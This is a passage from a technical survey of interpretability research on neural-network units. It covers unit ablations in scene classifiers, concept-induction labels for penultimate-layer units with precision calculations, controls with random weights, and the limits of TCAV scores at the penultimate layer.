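Bau and colleagues used this score to repeat the comparison between units and random directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, which made each new axis a mixture of all the old ones but lost no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if concepts were as easy to find in random directions as in units. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

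This is strong evidence against the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, at least for this layer. But a random direction is a weak comparison, because it gives each of the 256 units a typical weight of only 1/16 and so blends nearly everything the layer represents. The experiment did not test whether a carefully chosen direction would match snow better than the best unit does.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made both comparisons for 12 language models. They matched units of one model with units of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation optimised for the match did far better than either. In vision networks, they note, the original axes come much closer to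 the optimum. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, also report that axes are consistent across vision networks with different architectures and training objectives. That is hard to square with the earlier finding that trained networks often match each other less well, unit by unit, than untrained ones do.

The nonlinear activation function is probably part of why unit axes are special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes experiments with activation functions that single out directions other than the unit axes, in which activations clustered around those directions instead. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. At every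 layer, those trained towards the axes were more accurate. But the measure of alignment also reflects the overall arrangement of the activations, so some of the benefit may have come from imitating a trained network rather than from the axes themselves.

Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a network has readable units. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training) to AlexNet, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but its number of detectors fell substantially.

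### Removing units from a scene classifier

The removal experiments come from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene with 53.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 0.27%. They dissected the 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, after changing the method in two ways. The threshold marked the top 1% of positions, and a second network outlined the concepts, of which there were now 1,825. (The second network was itself imprecise, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects.)

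With the same cut-off of 4%, the units matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units sometimes matched the same concept, so 51 is not the number of object-detecting units. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. As a further check, Bau and colleagues used the unit's peak activation to separate aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, which the network had not trained on, and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

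They then set units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could tell each scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. The four units whose individual removal did most damage to ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing larger groups gave these results:

| Units in conv5_3 | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 scenes |
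|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result did not come from picking units that happened to look important on the test set.

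The 20 ski-resort units also helped the network classify other scenes. With equal numbers of test images per scene, misclassifying every ski resort image could lower accuracy over all 365 scenes by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too. This fits the study's finding that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important for many scenes, as one would expect of a unit that detects snow.

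These results concern conv5_3, VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which comes before the fully connected layers and so is not the penultimate layer. The experiment shows that the network depends on object-detecting units at this earlier stage, but not that the penultimate layer has such units, and it may well not. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in the fully connected hidden layers of an image classifier tended to respond to a variety of concepts. An image synthesised to activate one of these units strongly was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

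In 2017, Bau and colleagues gave AlexNet a ResNet-like penultimate layer. They removed its fully connected layers, widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and connected the averaged maps directly to the class scores. The modified network had many more concept detectors than the standard AlexNet, and its accuracy was only 0.5 points lower. The extra width may explain the additional detectors, and they did not report switching off units in this network.

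### From snow to the snow unit

In one of the 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of the units for beds, heads and sofas rose, although the photograph still showed the ski resort. This supports the link from these units to the output. It also shows that the snow unit responds to some pattern that usually accompanies snow but that someone can alter without removing the snow, so depending on the unit is not the same as depending on snow.

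Removing the object from the image is a more direct test of whether it activates the unit, a question that switching off the unit leaves open. *LINE* (2026) describes such a test on the averaged output of a ResNet-50, which is a true penultimate layer. The researchers used a generative image model to remove only the object that matched a unit's label and keep the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to near zero. These results are a few illustrative pairs of images, not a success rate over all units.

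### Average accuracy and the accuracy of one class

Two years before the VGG study, Morcos and colleagues had reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that class-selective units were no more important than others, both in the small classifiers described earlier and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from early layers, and the two were unrelated in later layers. They warned that studying networks through highly selective units might be misleading.

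Earlier studies had measured the loss of accuracy over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals in AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the loss for each class separately. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. Removing a unit lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the units in that layer.

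When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops for the individual classes, so a 50-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. This dilution can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues' smaller networks had only ten classes, but averaging also hides differences between units in those networks. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on each of the ten classes by 2 points. Overall accuracy falls by 2 points in both cases, even though unit A may be highly selective and unit B hardly selective at all.

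Zhou and colleagues found that switching off more selective units in the same AlexNet reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues would predict, but did more damage to the class each unit affected most. Both findings can be right because overall accuracy is an average over classes, which can hide a large drop in one class.

The largest of the 365 drops in class accuracy will look large partly by chance, because each class has at most a few hundred test images. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the rotated layer, where the same chance effect applies, and found that removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. They found this in both AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18, whose averaged output is the penultimate layer.

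A unit's label is only a rough guide to which scenes the network will recognize less accurately without that unit. A simple classifier could use the concepts that a unit matched to predict the most affected scene correctly 38.7% of the time, far above chance for 365 scenes. Results outside scene recognition are broadly similar. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered to most classes, others to specific classes and some to none. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons.

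Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units. Removing a unit can't settle this, because the rest of the network was trained to use its output. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs in 200 classes, moderate reductions raised accuracy by over 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

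This shows that a network can work without units dedicated to one class, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they have. It also does not rule out units for concepts. A snow unit that is active for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain huts has low class selectivity, so the penalty might not affect it.

### When several units do the same job

Removing one unit at a time can miss a concept that several units represent, and the extra layers after conv5_3 make this problem worse. Suppose two snow units each have activation 1 and a later step computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is their sum. The result is 2 − 1 = 1 with both units on, 1 − 0 = 1 with only one on, and 0 with both off. Removing either unit alone therefore has no effect, although together they supply the whole signal. At the penultimate layer, removing a unit that contributes to a logit always changes that logit, but it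 may not change accuracy, which changes only when one logit overtakes another.

Measures of information can instead overstate how much a network needs a neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two neurons that both score highly because each is informative about the class, even though the network could do without either one if it adjusted the other's outgoing weights. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the study's cumulative removals of units suggested that selectivity is beneficial, whereas its single removals agreed with the results of Morcos and colleagues.

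Removing units in groups avoids part of the difficulty. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that scene. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by over 40 after ten, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Another option is to remove a direction, which deletes a feature from every unit that shares it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed a language model's predictions, and recommends removing directions instead.

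In the VGG experiment, ski-resort accuracy fell almost to chance when the 20 most important units were switched off, so the other 492 units did not contain a working backup. They may still have contained enough information to replace the missing units, but the later layers had never learned to use it that way.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) looked for such unused information in penultimate layers. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the layer's units, and trained a new linear probe on that subset for a different image task. The table shows the share of units they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

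| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| ViT S-16, an image transformer | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

In VGG-16, about 205 randomly chosen units out of 4,096 were enough to classify CIFAR-10 images. Different random subsets of the same size performed similarly, so the useful information was spread across the layer. The share of units that could be removed depended heavily on the task. ResNet-50 needed 80% of its units to distinguish 102 kinds of flower.

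Because each subset got a new probe, these figures measure the information in the remaining units. The network's own readout weights might do much worse with the same units missing. The figures also make a successful probe harder to interpret. If almost any few hundred units are enough to recover a property, finding it in one chosen group is little reason to think that the network stores it there. However, Nanda and colleagues tested whole classification tasks, and a narrower concept such as snow could be concentrated in fewer units.

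## Sixty-four neurons labelled with a concept hierarchy

Network dissection compares where a unit is active in an image with the outlines of objects. This doesn't work for a unit in a fully connected layer, which gives a single number for the whole image. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University labels such units using only a list of the objects in each image. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to one small penultimate layer. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) added estimates of how often the labels mislead.

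The network is a ResNet50V2 fine-tuned to sort photographs from the ADE20K dataset into ten scenes, such as street, bathroom and skyscraper. It reached 86% accuracy on validation images. Its penultimate layer has 64 units, but because there are only ten classes, at least 55 of those dimensions have no effect on the probabilities it assigns to the scenes.

### From activations to a label

The method works as follows:

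1. Run 1,370 images through the network and record every unit's activation. Fourteen of the 64 units were never active, which left 50 to label.
2. For each unit, collect the positive images P, which activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative images N, which activate it to at most 20%. Ignore the images in between.
3. Link the images to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. ADE20K lists the objects in each image, and the software looks for classes with exactly the same names.
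4. Search for a description E that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. This search is called concept induction. A description can combine classes, so "mountain, bushes" means that the image contains both.
5. Score each description by its coverage and use the best one as the unit's label.

Coverage is the share of images that the description sorts correctly:

coverage(E) = (positives that fit E + negatives that do not fit E) / (all images in P and N)

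Dalal and colleagues value the method partly because the search uses explicit logic, so a person can trace how it produced a label. The network never receives the object lists.

All 50 labels had a coverage of at least 0.96, but even a poor label can have high coverage because negative images outnumber positive ones. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that fits no image would score 0.99. The label "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for unit 60, yet none of the 87 new images for that label activated the unit.

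### Testing the labels on new images

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and collected up to 200 pictures, the target images. They used 80% of these pictures to check the label, and confirmed it if at least 80% of that subset activated the unit. In the captions, "activate" means exceeding 80% of the unit's maximum. But a later table gives the same percentages for any activation above zero, so a unit evidently counted as active whenever its output was positive.

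They kept the remaining 20% of the images for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks target and non-target images together by activation and checks whether the target images rank higher than they would by chance. The test does not assume that activations follow a bell curve.

Unit 1 was labelled "cross_walk". The search returned 233 pictures, and 186 of them were used in the confirmation step. The unit was active on 165 of those (88.7%) and on 28.9% of the pictures for other labels. It was also active on 43 of the 47 pictures held back for the test, with a mean activation of 4.17, against 0.67 on non-target pictures. The crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were mostly computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. The unit was also active on some pictures of other roads and on 48% of the pictures for "bushes, bush".

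Of the 20 units with confirmed labels, 19 passed the test. The exception was the "building" unit, which was active on 81% of target and 73% of non-target pictures. Passing the test shows that a difference exists, but the difference can be small. The "slope" unit passed with p = 0.02, although its mean activation was 1.59 on slopes and 1.37 on everything else.

### CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of proposing labels. CLIP-Dissect used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find which of 20,000 common English words best fit a unit's activation pattern. GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and proposed what distinguished the positive ones.

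| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Units that also passed the test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Mean accuracy of linear probes for the proposed concepts | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |

(One of GPT-4's two failures has a z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.016, not the printed 0.164. The correct count is probably 26.)

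Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, which is true if one counts distinct labels, but GPT-4's labels were confirmed for more units. In a separate experiment, 265 people judged lists of concepts describing the difference between two sets of photographs, and preferred GPT-4's lists to concept induction's 63% of the time.

GPT-4 repeated labels because many of them were kinds of scene, such as "Living Room" and "Bathroom". These scene labels may describe the units better than the hierarchy's labels do. GPT-4 labelled unit 1 "Street Scene", and 92.1% of pictures for that label activated the unit, slightly more than for "cross_walk". Unit 8 was active on all the pictures for "shower_stall, cistern" and on 98.8% of those for "Bathroom". Street and bathroom are two of the network's ten output classes, and training tends to make activations within each class similar in this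 layer. A unit that responds to streets in general would be active on most pictures of crosswalks, so it could pass every test above. Comparing street photographs with and without crosswalks would show whether unit 1 responds to crosswalks or to streets in general, and ADE20K's object lists would make this fairly easy.

The probes also show that the layer can contain information about a concept even when the unit labelled with that concept does not respond to it. Unit 60 was labelled "paper_towels, jar", and no picture for that label activated it, but a linear probe on all 64 units recognised paper towels with 92% accuracy.

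### A second network

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with another dataset, SUN2012, and another architecture, InceptionV3. The study again used a 64-unit layer and the same ten scenes, except that snowy mountains replaced conference rooms. It collected up to 100 pictures per label. Of the 64 units, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of those passed the Mann–Whitney test. The three that failed were one of the two units labelled "cars", one of the two labelled "field", and the only one labelled "plant".

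Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 confirmed units with 19 on ADE20K, but the ADE20K study had 20 confirmed units. Its figure of 19 is both the number of units that passed the test and the number of different confirmed labels, for which Sen Sarma and colleagues have 29 and 24. The method works on a second network, but the higher count does not show that InceptionV3 has more interpretable units, since the dataset and the number of test pictures also changed.

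Six units share the label "snowy_mountain", and a seventh has "snow, mountain". Snowy mountain is also an output class of this network, so these units may just be responding to the class. The six are not interchangeable, since their activity on non-target pictures ranges from 41% to 68%. Still, calling any one of them "the snowy-mountain unit" would be misleading, and removing only that unit would leave the other five.

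### What an active unit reveals

The confirmation rule measures only recall, the share of target images that activate the unit. A unit that was active on every picture would pass with any label. Someone who wants to use the label needs its precision, which is the chance that the concept is present when the unit is active. If r is the recall, f the share of non-target images that activate the unit, and p the share of all images that contain the concept, then

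precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In the SUN2012 network, the crosswalk unit is active on 81% of target images and 23% of others. Among 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a crosswalk, it would be active on about 41 of the 50 and 222 of the other 950. Only 15% of the photographs that activate it would contain a crosswalk. The table gives the same calculation for other units.

| Label | Target images | Other images | Precision if 5% contain the concept | Precision if 50% do |
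|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% | 17% | 80% |
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 15% | 78% |
| Snowy mountain (unit 54) | 93% | 41% | 11% | 69% |
| Fence | 99% | 78% | 6% | 56% |

The fence unit has almost perfect recall, but its activity raises the chance that an image contains a fence only from 5% to 6%. Its inactivity is much more informative, lowering the chance to 0.3%. The dishwasher unit has the best ratio of target to non-target activity of the 32 confirmed units, but if its concept appeared in 5% of images, its label would still usually be wrong when the unit was active.

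These figures depend on the non-target pictures, which came from searches for the other labels. Some of those pictures may contain the concept, which would make the precision look too low. For example, pictures of roads often include crosswalks. But false alarms would probably be more common in a collection of only street photographs.

### Error margins

The calculation treats a unit as either on or off, but strong activity is better evidence than weak activity. Dalal and colleagues therefore measured what share of non-target pictures activated each unit above several thresholds. For the ADE20K crosswalk unit, the share fell from 28.2% for any activation to 6.8% above 20% of the unit's maximum, 1.5% above 40% and 0.5% above 60%. Their tables give the recall only for the lowest threshold, so it is unclear how many crosswalks the higher thresholds would miss.

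They call these shares error margins and checked them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, for which paid online workers filled in missing annotations. For 28 of the 33 labels, the share of non-target images that activated the neuron at all was lower than among the web pictures, which supports their conclusion that the margins carry over. But the share that activated it above 60% of its maximum was higher for 18 of the 33. The crosswalk neuron exceeded 40% of its maximum on 9.8% of the ADE20K photographs without a crosswalk, about six times the estimate from web pictures.

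The name "error margin" is also misleading. It refers to the share of pictures without a concept that activate the unit, but the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common the concept is. The unit labelled "buffet" exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of non-buffet pictures, and Dalal and colleagues mistakenly infer that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. If 100 out of 10,000 images showed a buffet, then even with its full recall of 84% at this threshold, the unit would detect 84 buffets and raise about 1,200 false alarms, so 94% of its detections would be wrong.

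Combining units helps more. One skyscraper unit was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. Requiring four units with related labels to be active together reduced these figures to 81% and 13%. If 5% of images show a skyscraper, this requirement raises precision from about 9% to 24% but misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers.

### Verifying a label before accepting it

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made the check part of the labelling. They first keep only units that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one. They crop the images that activate each unit most strongly to the region responsible, then sort the crops into groups, because a unit may respond to several things. They use CLIP to propose two concepts for each group. To verify a concept, they make new pictures of it with an image generator and measure the activation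 rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary test images do. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the rate was 98% for "Curly Dense Coat" and 26% for "Small Round Beards", so they rejected the second label.

On the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, labels from this method had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Newer methods did worse, including DnD, which uses language models to write descriptions (51.5%), and WWW, which also considers where a unit is active and how much it contributes to the prediction (50.2%). Part of the lead comes from the scoring, because Ji and colleagues discard labels whose rate is below the average and then average the rest, which automatically raises the score. Without the verification step, their method scored 72.9%, still well above CLIP-Dissect.

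The activation rate can be higher than recall on ordinary photographs, because a unit by definition exceeds the threshold on only 1% of the test images. If 5% of those images show a curly coat, the unit can exceed the threshold on at most a fifth of them, however high its activation rate on generated pictures. A high rate therefore shows that clear, typical examples of the concept activate the unit strongly, but not that most examples do. Generated pictures are also less suitable for unusual data. For a network trained on satellite images, the method's rate fell to 75.5%, though CLIP-Dissect's was only 43.2%.

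### Units that respond to a missing concept

All these methods start from the images that activate a unit most, so they tend to overlook concepts that switch it off. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from something that detects the concept and a source of positive input, such as another concept or a constant. For example, a unit could combine "looks like a border collie" with "has no features of a Leonberger", another breed of dog. The images that activate it most would all show border collies, so a labelling method would call it a collie unit.

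To look for such units, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The patch was either random or one of the eight from the whole validation set that activated the unit least. In a ResNet-50, the mean activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random one and 0.03 with a least-activating one. The effects of random and least-activating patches differed significantly for 2,036 of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-50, 615 of 768 in the image transformer ViT-B/16, and all 512 in VGG19.

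None of these measurements comes from the penultimate layer as defined here. The ResNet measurements come from just before the final addition and ReLU, and the VGG19 measurements come from the last convolutional layer. For the transformer, Hesse and colleagues used the vectors of image patches because the CLS vector, which the readout uses, barely responded to the pasted patches. However, measuring before the ReLU makes it possible to distinguish a unit that a concept suppresses from one that nothing in the image activates, since both output zero after the ReLU.

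Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression changes predictions. For each image that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important unit in the penultimate layer and pasted its eight least-activating patches into the image. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. But the patches also add evidence for other classes, as when they show parts of a Leonberger. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% with random patches. Absence therefore affects some decisions, but most of the original effect depended on evidence that the patches added.

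This might explain labels such as "fence". A unit that is active on 78% of pictures without a fence may be easier to describe by what makes it inactive, such as some feature of indoor scenes. Sen Sarma and colleagues did not look for features that make units inactive.

### Controls and interventions that are missing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders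 found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

One remedy is to run the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results. In the paper's test of this on probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. The paper describes this comparison as a low bar. Its main proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, by reporting its uncertainty and checking whether other explanations fit the network equally well. The comparison with random weights does take little compute. If a trained network gives more confirmed labels than each of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

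The concept-induction studies compare responses to target and non-target pictures in a trained network, but they don't report the same comparison for an untrained one. This omission matters because the 80% rule can be easy to pass. The ADE20K unit labelled "central_reservation" was active on 96% of target pictures and 85% of the others, so it would probably have passed with many different labels. An untrained network may well contain units that are active on nearly every picture. Correcting for 20 comparisons would remove "slope" and "footboard, chain" from the labels that passed the Mann–Whitney test, leaving 17. The crosswalk unit's response is far too strong for this correction to matter.

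Randomising only the 64-unit layer would be more informative than randomising the whole network. The layers below it already produce features that distinguish bathrooms from streets, and a random mixture of those features might also be active on most pictures of shower stalls. If such mixtures had as many confirmed labels as the trained units, the labels would reflect the earlier layers and the test rather than anything special about the 64 units. Randomly rotating the trained layer, as Bau and colleagues did with a convolutional layer, would test whether its units are easier to label than arbitrary directions.

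The results on absence need the same control. Even in an untrained network, some patches activate a unit less than others, and pasting in the patches that activate it least would probably reduce its average activation. The finding that nearly every unit in the ResNet can be suppressed may therefore be weak evidence of what the network learned, and the changed predictions are better evidence.

None of the three concept-induction studies changed a unit and measured the effect on the output. This effect would be simple to calculate in these networks, because 64 units and ten classes give only 640 readout weights. For the six snowy-mountain units, one could add up their contributions to the snowy-mountain logit, subtract their contributions to the logit of the next-highest class, and count how many photographs would change class without them. Ji and colleagues switched off individual units, but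 they show the result for only one unit in their ResNet-50. That unit responded most strongly to cats' eyes, and removing it lowered accuracy mainly for cats and related animals.

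## Concept directions in skin-lesion, face and text classifiers

The labelling methods above start from a unit and look for a concept that fits it. To find a concept activation vector (CAV), a researcher instead chooses a concept, collects examples of it and looks for a direction in the layer that fits them, so the concept doesn't need its own unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and TCAV (testing with CAVs), a score for how a class depends on a concept. Other researchers have since applied TCAV to classifiers of skin lesions, faces and online comments. At the penultimate layer, the score depends only on the sign of a single dot product.

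### From example images to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and random images for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network, record one layer's activations, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
3. Take the vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the CAV.
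4. For each image x of class k, compute how fast the logit zₖ rises as the layer's activations a move along v. This is the sensitivity, Sₖ(x) = ∇zₖ(a) · v, where ∇zₖ(a) lists how strongly the logit responds to each unit.
5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity:

TCAVₖ = |{x ∈ Xₖ : Sₖ(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

If the zebra class scores 1 for stripes, moving the activations slightly towards stripes raises the zebra logit on every zebra photograph. A score of 0.5 is neutral. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity and that one could also use its size.

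Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues train many vectors for each concept, typically 500, each with a new batch of random images. They accept the result only if the mean score differs significantly from 0.5.

TCAV was tested on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. How often the caption was wrong varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself. For cabs, this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score at grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2.

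### One answer for every input

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that the score can only be 0 or 1 at the penultimate layer. The proof takes one line. Since zₖ = Wₖ·h + bₖ, moving h by a small amount ε along v changes the logit at the rate

Sₖ(x) = [Wₖ·(h + εv) + bₖ − Wₖ·h − bₖ] / ε = Wₖ·v

The sensitivity does not depend on the activations h, so it is the same for every image. The score is 1 if Wₖ·v is positive, because every image then counts toward it, and 0 otherwise.

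The wolf and husky classifier from the first section has units for fur, snow and water. If the CAV for snow is v = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the dot product for wolf is 0.6 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.86, and for husky it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.21.

| | Wolf | Husky | Wolf minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with v | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | |
| Product after subtracting 1 from both snow weights | −0.04 | −0.69 | 0.65 |
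| TCAV score after the subtraction | 0 | 0 | |

Snow is stronger evidence for wolf than for husky, although both classes score 1. Moving one unit along v raises wolf's margin over husky by 0.65, which takes the probability of wolf from about 65% to 78% for the photograph in the first section. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the size of a positive product, so even a product of 0.001 would have scored 1.

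The last two rows show that two classifiers that give identical probabilities can get opposite TCAV scores, which is a worse problem. As explained earlier, this subtraction changes no probability, but it lowers both scores from 1 to 0. The difference between the products is the same for both classifiers, so it is the better number to report.

Another remedy is to measure sensitivity in probabilities instead of logits. As h moves along v, the logarithm of class k's probability pₖ changes at the rate

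Wₖ·v − Σⱼ pⱼ(Wⱼ·v)

With more than two classes, the sign of this expression can differ between images. For example, suppose the network also has a polar-bear class whose product with v is 1.5. If it gives a photograph 60% for wolf and 40% for husky, the rate for wolf is 0.4 × (0.86 − 0.21) = 0.26. If the other 40% is for polar bear instead, the rate is 0.4 × (0.86 − 1.5) = −0.26. The sign changes because snow is stronger evidence for wolf than for husky, but weaker evidence for wolf than for polar bear. A score based on logits can't show this change.

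The proof also changes what an average score means. When researchers train 30 vectors and report a mean of 0.9 at the penultimate layer, the product was positive for 27 of the 30. The mean measures how stable the sign is when the comparison images change, not the share of images that the concept affects.

### Do earlier layers agree?

Aslam and colleagues propose using the penultimate layer's score as a stand-in for scores at nearby earlier layers, because a single product is faster to compute than a sensitivity for every image. They tested this with three image networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3) and a text network, RoBERTa-base. Their five datasets were CelebA (photographs of celebrities), ISIC-2019 (skin lesions), ImageNet, a set of synthetic shapes, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used 28 concepts in 50 pairings of class and concept. For the melanoma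 classifiers, the concepts were eight signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks or a regular pigment network, with 70 images each.

RoBERTa's usual output stage contains a nonlinear step, so Aslam and colleagues took the vector after that step, which is the penultimate layer as defined here. They measured the agreement between a layer l and the penultimate layer p as

A = average over concepts of (1 − |TCAV at l − TCAV at p|)

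which is 1 if all scores match and 0 if all are opposite.

They also compared two ways of finding v. The usual one is to train a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose boundary depends mainly on the examples closest to it. The other subtracts the mean activation of the comparison examples from that of the concept examples. The table shows the agreement with class means first, then with an SVM.

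| Layer tested, counting back | ResNet50, melanoma | ResNet50, ImageNet | DenseNet121, melanoma | DenseNet121, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 / 0.762 | 1.000 / 0.950 | 0.896 / 0.870 | 0.200 / 0.515 |
| Second | 0.998 / 0.735 | 0.662 / 0.932 | 0.548 / 0.831 | 0.999 / 0.711 |
| Third | 0.989 / 0.756 | 0.631 / 0.795 | 0.793 / 0.818 | 0.964 / 0.844 |
| Fourth | 0.903 / 0.678 | 0.352 / 0.540 | 0.888 / 0.846 | 0.529 / 0.755 |
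| Fifth | 0.885 / 0.708 | 0.244 / 0.443 | 0.947 / 0.848 | 1.000 / 0.788 |

Across all the image experiments, class means gave agreement above 0.75 in 45 of 60 combinations of network, dataset and layer, and an SVM did so in 35. In the text network, class means gave agreement of 1.000 at all five layers, while the SVM gave between 0.440 and 0.697. Class means also usually gave steadier scores when the comparison examples changed.

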